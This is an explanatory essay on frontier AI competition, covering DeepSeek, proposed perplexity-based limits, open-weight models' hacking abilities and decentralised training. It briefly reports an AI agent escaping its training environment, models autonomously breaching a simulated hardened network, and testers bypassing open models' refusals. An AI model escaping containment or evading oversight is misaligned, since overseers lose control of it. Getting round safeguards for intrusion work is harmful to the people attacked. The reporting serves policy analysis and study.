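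The cost that newspapers quoted, about $5.6 million, was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report on V3, the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and said the total left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the additional training that produced R1 at $294,000. If V3's final training run used less than a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the three companies Epoch AI examined, the true cost was above $22 million before wages. That is still cheap, since Grok 4's training run later the same year took almost 90 times as many chip-hours as V3's.

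DeepSeek's arrival surprised the public more than it surprised its competitors. Amodei told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer. He counted three to five American companies that could build frontier or near-frontier models, and now one Chinese company. In the model's terms, the extra team had already been in the race for some time, and R1 mainly changed what everyone knew about it.

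Investors reacted within a week. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. But much of what his administration did that month cannot have been a response to R1. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety the day R1 came out, as he had promised during his campaign. The Stargate data-centre project, which he announced with OpenAI the next day, had been in preparation for months.

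The measures that were clearly responses to DeepSeek were narrower. The US Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states told staff not to use its products on government devices. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for official evaluations of Chinese models. That autumn the Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that they were behind American models in performance and security.

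The effect on chip exports is harder to judge. Amodei said that DeepSeek's releases had made export controls "even more existentially important", and members of Congress asked for tighter rules. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, though DeepSeek may not have been the reason. The administration reversed course in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

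Nobody has published a measure of precautions before and after R1 that could settle whether the newcomer made the leading companies less careful, as the model predicts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would bring some releases forward, but he had already promised the next one, o3-mini, before R1 appeared. The safety framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025 is better evidence. It allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement and a finding that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and the document did not single out DeepSeek. Still, the revision made company policy of the same reasoning that leads team A to reduce its safety in the example.

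Beijing first honoured DeepSeek. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and another with President Xi Jinping in February. Restrictions followed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and that provincial officials were screening would-be investors. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures had forced it to return to Nvidia's.

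All three reports relied on unnamed sources, and none described the state taking ownership. They do all suggest that a private company lost some freedom over its staff, money and suppliers once it had shown what it could do. OpenAI made a stronger claim in March 2025, when it told the White House that the company was "state-controlled". That is rhetoric unless control includes the kind of pressure that the newspapers described.

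### Promising to stop alone

If a close rival makes the leader careless, the leader could try to commit to precautions in advance. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such a commitment while competitors continued. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would now consider a delay when it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

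The model supports part of this reasoning. A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful, and a team that stops unconditionally may only change who wins. But the new condition leaves the promise weak, because Anthropic no longer promises to wait in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, worried in the same magazine that without firm thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

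Companies can still pause when they want to. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company chose when to end that pause. A standing promise is harder to keep because it applies even when the company would prefer to continue.

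By then Anthropic was asking everyone to show restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

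Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning that race and objected to letting the industry police itself. Competitors that are behind have a practical reason to share his suspicion, since a speed limit proposed by the leading company can look like a way to keep its lead.

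### A limit measured by perplexity

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the one that came next. If it gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Engineers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

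Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that progress in prediction is therefore what to track. He published OpenAI's scores while acknowledging that they let competitors see more clearly where the company stood.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, based a policy proposal on this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that companies had to share the same rules so that cautious ones would not fall behind. As Constantin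 observed, the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of relying on loss.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which software rewards the model for solving problems. In Kaplan's examples, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model,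 first.

The second drawback is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

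Outside commentators had already seen some of these problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but noted that scores also vary with the test text and how a model splits words into pieces, which makes it hard to compare companies. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little on OpenAI's chart, so a perplexity cap would have registered hardly any of the progress between them.

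In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their overall ability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would behave similarly, particularly if companies under a cap could improve their models only through the later stages of training.

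Counting compute instead would also leave gaps. A limit at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the figure in California's SB 53, could miss models at the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A follower may therefore need less compute to catch up than the largest known training runs suggest.

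Anthropic's chart of the scores included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI and Anthropic now each know roughly where the other stands. If they are merely racing, this knowledge may make both less careful, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. But nobody can agree on a limit without knowing who is near it, and Armstrong and colleagues accepted that secrecy gets in the way of trust. Publishing the scores is therefore worth the risk only if an agreement follows.

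### If a close follower stays out

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic do agree but a company like DeepSeek does not. The model's rule for the leader gives a first estimate of how much their pact would help. Say the leader is at 0.8, its nearest rival at 0.75 and the outsider at 0.6, with enmity at 0.5 again. When all three race, the leader's margin is 0.05, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the first two make a pact and keep it, the leader is racing only the outsider, so its margin rises to 0.2, its safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The incomplete pact still helps a good deal, but complete safety would require the outsider to be at 0.3 or below.

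In practice, though, followers keep advancing, so a speed limit shrinks the lead that lets the leaders slow down. If the leaders slowed to half speed, the most Ivanov's estimate allows, a follower six months behind who kept its pace would catch up in a year. A three-month lead would last six months. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a pact that excludes their makers could allow some time for safety work but would soon need new members or an end date.

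If the leader slows down, the follower might slow down too, because followers generally save effort by learning from the company ahead what is possible. R1, for example, applied an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. How much of a follower's pace comes from the leader is unknown, and the case for a partial slowdown depends heavily on it.

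The effect of an extra competitor also depends on how much the leaders fear it. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the model, this corresponds to high enmity. With enmity at 1 instead of 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 over the outsider leaves a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in one AI model would turn into military domination. If he is right, American companies could accept a smaller lead and take more care.

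The outsider may also be willing to join an agreement not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between states is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that nobody race and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reason that a technology strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and that rivals might attack the project before it was finished. A government that saw these risks would care more about being sure its rival wasn't racing than about winning, and the hard part would be checking that the rival kept its word.

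Their argument is about states, and they expected only well-resourced states to be able to build superintelligence. It applies less well to a hedge fund's AI company such as DeepSeek, whose owner may care more about the prize and less about the balance of power than a state would. Beijing's tighter hold on DeepSeek could help here. The company's staff cannot travel freely and its investors need official approval, so if the Chinese government signed an agreement, it could probably make DeepSeek comply. American companies cannot bring DeepSeek into a pact on their own, and the hardest newcomer to include would be one that answers to no government.

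## Models whose weights anyone can download

A company that stays out of a pact can also weaken it by publishing its model's weights. Any government, business or criminal gang with enough chips can then run a capable model without paying to train one. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which caused great political alarm, and other companies have since done the same with much stronger models. At the start of December 2026, the most capable of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

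### Who releases weights, and why

Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. It put them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so that others could run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Franzen (2026) explained in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot made the model by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July.

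Willison (2026) picked out one notable restriction in K3's licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A criminal gang would ignore the licence. Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and not "open source", a term that usually implies no such restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined met this requirement. Outsiders can run and modify these models, but they do not learn how to make one.

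Moonshot said it wanted to spread advanced AI faster and promote research towards AGI, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It also had a practical reason to release the weights, because a company short of chips can still gain users if other companies run its model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computers to serve them. The licence also lets Moonshot bargain with the largest companies that run its model.

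Amazon released its model Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon rents out data centres, so it earns money when customers run a free model there. The French company Mistral had released Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Ergo and Large 4 each have about a third as many parameters as K3.1 Pro.

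### What it costs to run one

A one-terabyte model, which has about a trillion parameters at one byte each, fits on two servers with eight H100s each, leaving 280 gigabytes for the text it is processing. The two servers cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year if run continuously, at the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four are enough.

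K3.1 Pro is larger. Engineers often compress big models to half a byte per parameter, which would bring it down to 1.5 terabytes. It would then need three H100 servers, at $48 an hour, or a single server of eight B300s.

Someone who doesn't need secrecy can pay a company to run the model instead of renting servers. Soon after Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model read and $15 per million that it wrote. These companies can monitor and ban their customers, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, but nobody has that control over a group that runs its own copy of the model.

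Running costs are also falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about thirteenfold a year. A score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than eighteen months later, 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop is far faster than the average, so the rate for any particular task could be very different from the average.

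The hardware needed for a given level of performance falls too. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match, within a year, the performance frontier models had at the start of that year.

### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public. The first public closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights and 93 days before Raschka's calculation on 3 December. Ergo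 scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The difference between 64 and 93 days shows that this kind of lag depends on when someone measures it. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. An average over a longer period is steadier. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates one for January to May 2026, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

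The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) measured it in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, using a version of the same index for hacking and related skills. In October the best open model on this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found a slightly smaller gap that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the previous model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software and taking programs apart to see how they work. On simulated attacks with many steps, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of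 six to ten months through most of 2025.

Raschka's figure differs from the cybersecurity figures partly because closed models improved unusually sharply at hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. The best open model overall also may not be the best at hacking. Moonshot said it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

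Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores better on them than it would on new questions.

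All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that companies have released or let outsiders test. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open models therefore probably lag further behind the models OpenAI and Anthropic use internally, though outsiders cannot measure that lag.

### When an open model might break into a hardened network

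The lag matters most when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can yet do. AISI reported an example on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had asked three OpenAI models to break, without human help, into Zero Energy, a simulated network it had built for a fictional company that does sensitive research. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which had weak defences and a planted way in. AISI says Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted way in.

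Each model started on one computer with access to the network but no password. Its goal was to recover an encoded form of the administrator's password for the research department, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

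The two successful models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about how the defended services worked, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

The test was still easier than many real attacks, given the conditions Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September onwards. A misconfigured router let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users,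 unlike almost any large organisation's network.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, an open model should match it in March or early April 2027. An open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would follow in May or June. Renting H100s to run a one-terabyte model would cost less than $500 per break-in, if the model worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run.

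Raschka's three-month lag would put the first date at the beginning of December 2026, but a lag in overall ability is a poor guide to the lag in hacking ability. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had already passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index in October. That does not mean K3.1 Pro could solve the Zero Energy network, for which AISI has so far published results only for OpenAI's models.

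Better supporting software could bring the date forward. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap software to guide the models then closed the gap between them. AISI likewise expects that such software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve on the results of its own tests. A criminal with some skill may therefore not have to wait for an open model that can do everything alone.

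The date could also slip. The lag is an average over many tasks, but progress on Zero Energy was more abrupt, since one model failed every run and its successor passed every run that finished. AISI warned that its earlier measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that closed models made in April. Developers may also hold back their weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). That delay lasted only weeks, so spring 2027 remains a reasonable guess for planning.

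### The dispute over release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with further training.

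Some open models rarely refuse requests. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its judgment that the release significantly helps attackers deserves some caution. But the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong at hacking, and Epoch AI has shown what someone who downloads the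 model could do with it.

Epoch AI's test used Firefox, whose source code is public. A fix for a security flaw can appear in that code before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

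Defenders can use the same abilities. A hospital or small software company could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines to look for flaws in its code without sending that code to a foreign supplier. AISI adds that users can adapt open models to their own tasks, that no provider can change or retire a model they depend on, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software and could start fixing them before attackers had a comparable model. But under this arrangement Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and organisations it did not select had to wait.

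Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues for open models even though attackers can use them against its own product. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers using a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava. He compares today's leading AI companies to a company that once tried to control how people reached the web. Mozilla also argues from price, saying that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a standard index and cost 60% as much.

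The political case for open weights has grown stronger since the Commerce Department's June order. Anthropic's customers around the world lost Fable 5 in one evening, and no official or company could have taken a downloaded model away from its users. Open weights also provide some of the competition that Davidson and his co-authors rely on to stop a company's insiders from seizing power. A model three months behind may be a useful check on those insiders, but it could be too far behind if AI research speeds up sharply.

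In a post that Scientific American quoted, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would have trouble charging high prices in such a world. Mozilla reported that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. A ban could have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but it would not have removed K3 from computers in other countries.

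If open models really lag closed ones by six months in cybersecurity, restricting a closed model still gives defenders useful time. Organisations can repair a lot of software in six months, provided they know what to fix and users install the updates. On that estimate, Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had come close enough to make such restrictions pointless. An open release ends the delay for everyone at once. The case for release is therefore strong for most models and weakest for one with a new and dangerous capability that defenders have not prepared for.

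### Joining the race or acquiring a weapon

A group that downloads K3.1 Pro has the same model as Moonshot, but it lacks the chips and staff to make the next one. It can use the model as a tool, and possibly as a weapon, but it hasn't joined the race to build better AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of that race, a leader takes less care when its closest rival catches up. A group with only a few servers is too far from building a competing model to have that effect.

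A medium-sized company can go further, because improving a finished model costs much less than making one. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as training V3. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 in a similar way, and other companies can start from the same published weights. These companies could compete with the leaders in a field such as medicine or programming, but they would depend on someone else for each new base model.

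Barnett argues that a downloadable model able to do AI research by itself could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, with no large training run for inspectors to find. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and limits on what human researchers may study would be much less effective. He considers the release of a model this dangerous almost impossible to reverse.

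A small group would still have few chips for experiments. Sixteen H100s running for a year provide about 140,000 chip-hours, and Grok 4's training run used about 1,750 times as many. Even if the compute needed fell sixtyfold each year, the fastest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett found, it would take almost two years before sixteen H100s could train a model equal to Grok 4 in a year. An AI doing the research might find savings faster than people do, but it would still have to test its ideas, and the big developers could run far more copies of it and far more experiments. The group would probably fall further behind them, but its AI might still become capable enough to be dangerous.

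Nobody can deter or even identify everyone who downloads a model, and renting two or three servers attracts no attention. Governments can therefore act only on the developer, before the model is released. Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral all have offices, staff and a home government that could forbid a release or require tests first. This control depends on the developer needing its own large, visible cluster to train the model.

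## Training a model across many scattered computers

Governments can put pressure on Moonshot, Amazon or Mistral because each needs a large cluster of chips to train its models. Several start-ups are trying to remove that need through decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model together over ordinary internet connections. If this worked for the most advanced models, volunteers or small firms could pool their chips to build one without a large data centre, and a regulator who watched only large data centres would not notice.

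### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A large developer keeps many copies of the model on different groups of chips and gives each group a different share of the training text. Each group calculates a gradient, which contains one number for every weight and shows how the weights should change to predict that text better. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. No group can start the next step until the average is ready. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update one another several times a second.

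Engineers design data centres around these exchanges. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second, more than a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

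Waiting for every machine also makes the run fragile, since one broken machine stops all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a recent saved copy. In a network of home computers, a machine may drop out every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make hardly any progress.

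### How DiLoCo works

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which lets the copies of a model drift apart for a while before bringing them back together. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure, which goes like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
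2. Each trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference records how far its copy has moved.
4. The participants send in their differences, and the software averages them.
5. An outer update moves the shared weights by an amount based on this average. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so that changes most copies agree on build up over time. Everyone then downloads the new weights and begins another round.

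Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two participants lower it to 0.90 and 0.94 in their local steps. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the simplest outer update sets the shared weight to 0.92. An update that also takes earlier rounds into account would lower the weight a little further if those rounds had lowered it too.

Participants can also shrink the messages they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights and rounds them coarsely, which makes each message about 146 times smaller. The participant stores whatever it left out and adds most of that to the next round's changes, so little is permanently lost.

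A model of 10 billion weights that needs 100,000 training steps illustrates the savings. At 32 bits per weight, an uncompressed update is 320 gigabits. Sending one and receiving another takes a participant almost three hours at 60 megabits a second each way. The table gives the total communication time, assuming that the replies compress as well as the updates do.

| When participants exchange updates | Home connection (60 megabits a second) | Office connection (1 gigabit a second) |
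|---|---|---|
| Every step | 34 years | 2 years |
| Every 500 steps | 25 days | 36 hours |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146 times | 4 hours | 15 minutes |

If each step takes 23 seconds of computing, the computing takes about 27 days. A home participant who exchanged full updates every 500 steps would then spend almost half the time waiting. Compression would make the wait negligible.

Larger models need more bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a model with 405 billion weights and found that keeping its chips busy half the time would require a connection of 126.5 gigabits a second if the computers exchanged data at every step, or 0.7 gigabits a second if they did so every 300 steps. Even the slower connection is more than ten times as fast as a typical home upload, so training a model of that size over home connections would also require compression.

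Training the copies separately can make the final model worse. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) explains that two copies can settle on different solutions, so that averaging their weights gives a worse model than either copy. Charles and colleagues found that with eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, models of 4 and 10 billion weights did slightly better than they did with ordinary training.

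The penalty therefore shrinks as models grow and rises as participants join. Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that a network of 10,000 might need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality, though the second figure is a long extrapolation. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested between 8 and 96 copies of a model and found that a better algorithm for the local steps reduces the penalty considerably, although adding copies still lowers quality.

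The original DiLoCo also made all participants wait for the slowest one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the result while training continues. A group that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight such groups kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also work around failures. Real models with up to 9 billion weights trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

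### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI, which runs a network called Templar, have done the most to show that the method works outside a single company's data centres. Pluralis Research has trained a smaller model on much less powerful machines.

| Model | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
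| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 at once, with eight H100s each | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research), early version | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Up to 20 at once, with at least eight B200s each | 67.1% |
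| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 computers over 40 days | Not compared |

The compute figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B are calculated using the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who gave the first three models the same test. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and Consilience did no better.

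INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, also did poorly, scoring below a smaller model that Meta had released the year before. But Epoch AI rated it about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute. That suggests INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because its developers had so little compute.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which got 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text, though Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. The comparison makes Covenant-72B look stronger than it is, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B from March 2026. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported 87.1% for the base version of V3, which had the slight advantage of seeing five worked examples in each prompt. V3 used about seven times as much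 compute as Covenant-72B, so even a good training run on scattered computers was well behind a conventional model more than a year older.

Anyone could join Templar without approval, but they needed a data-centre server with eight B200s, which few households own. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues say they did this on connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads. But at the paper's compression rate, one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading everyone else's updates would take even longer, so the participants' connections were probably much faster than the paper suggests.

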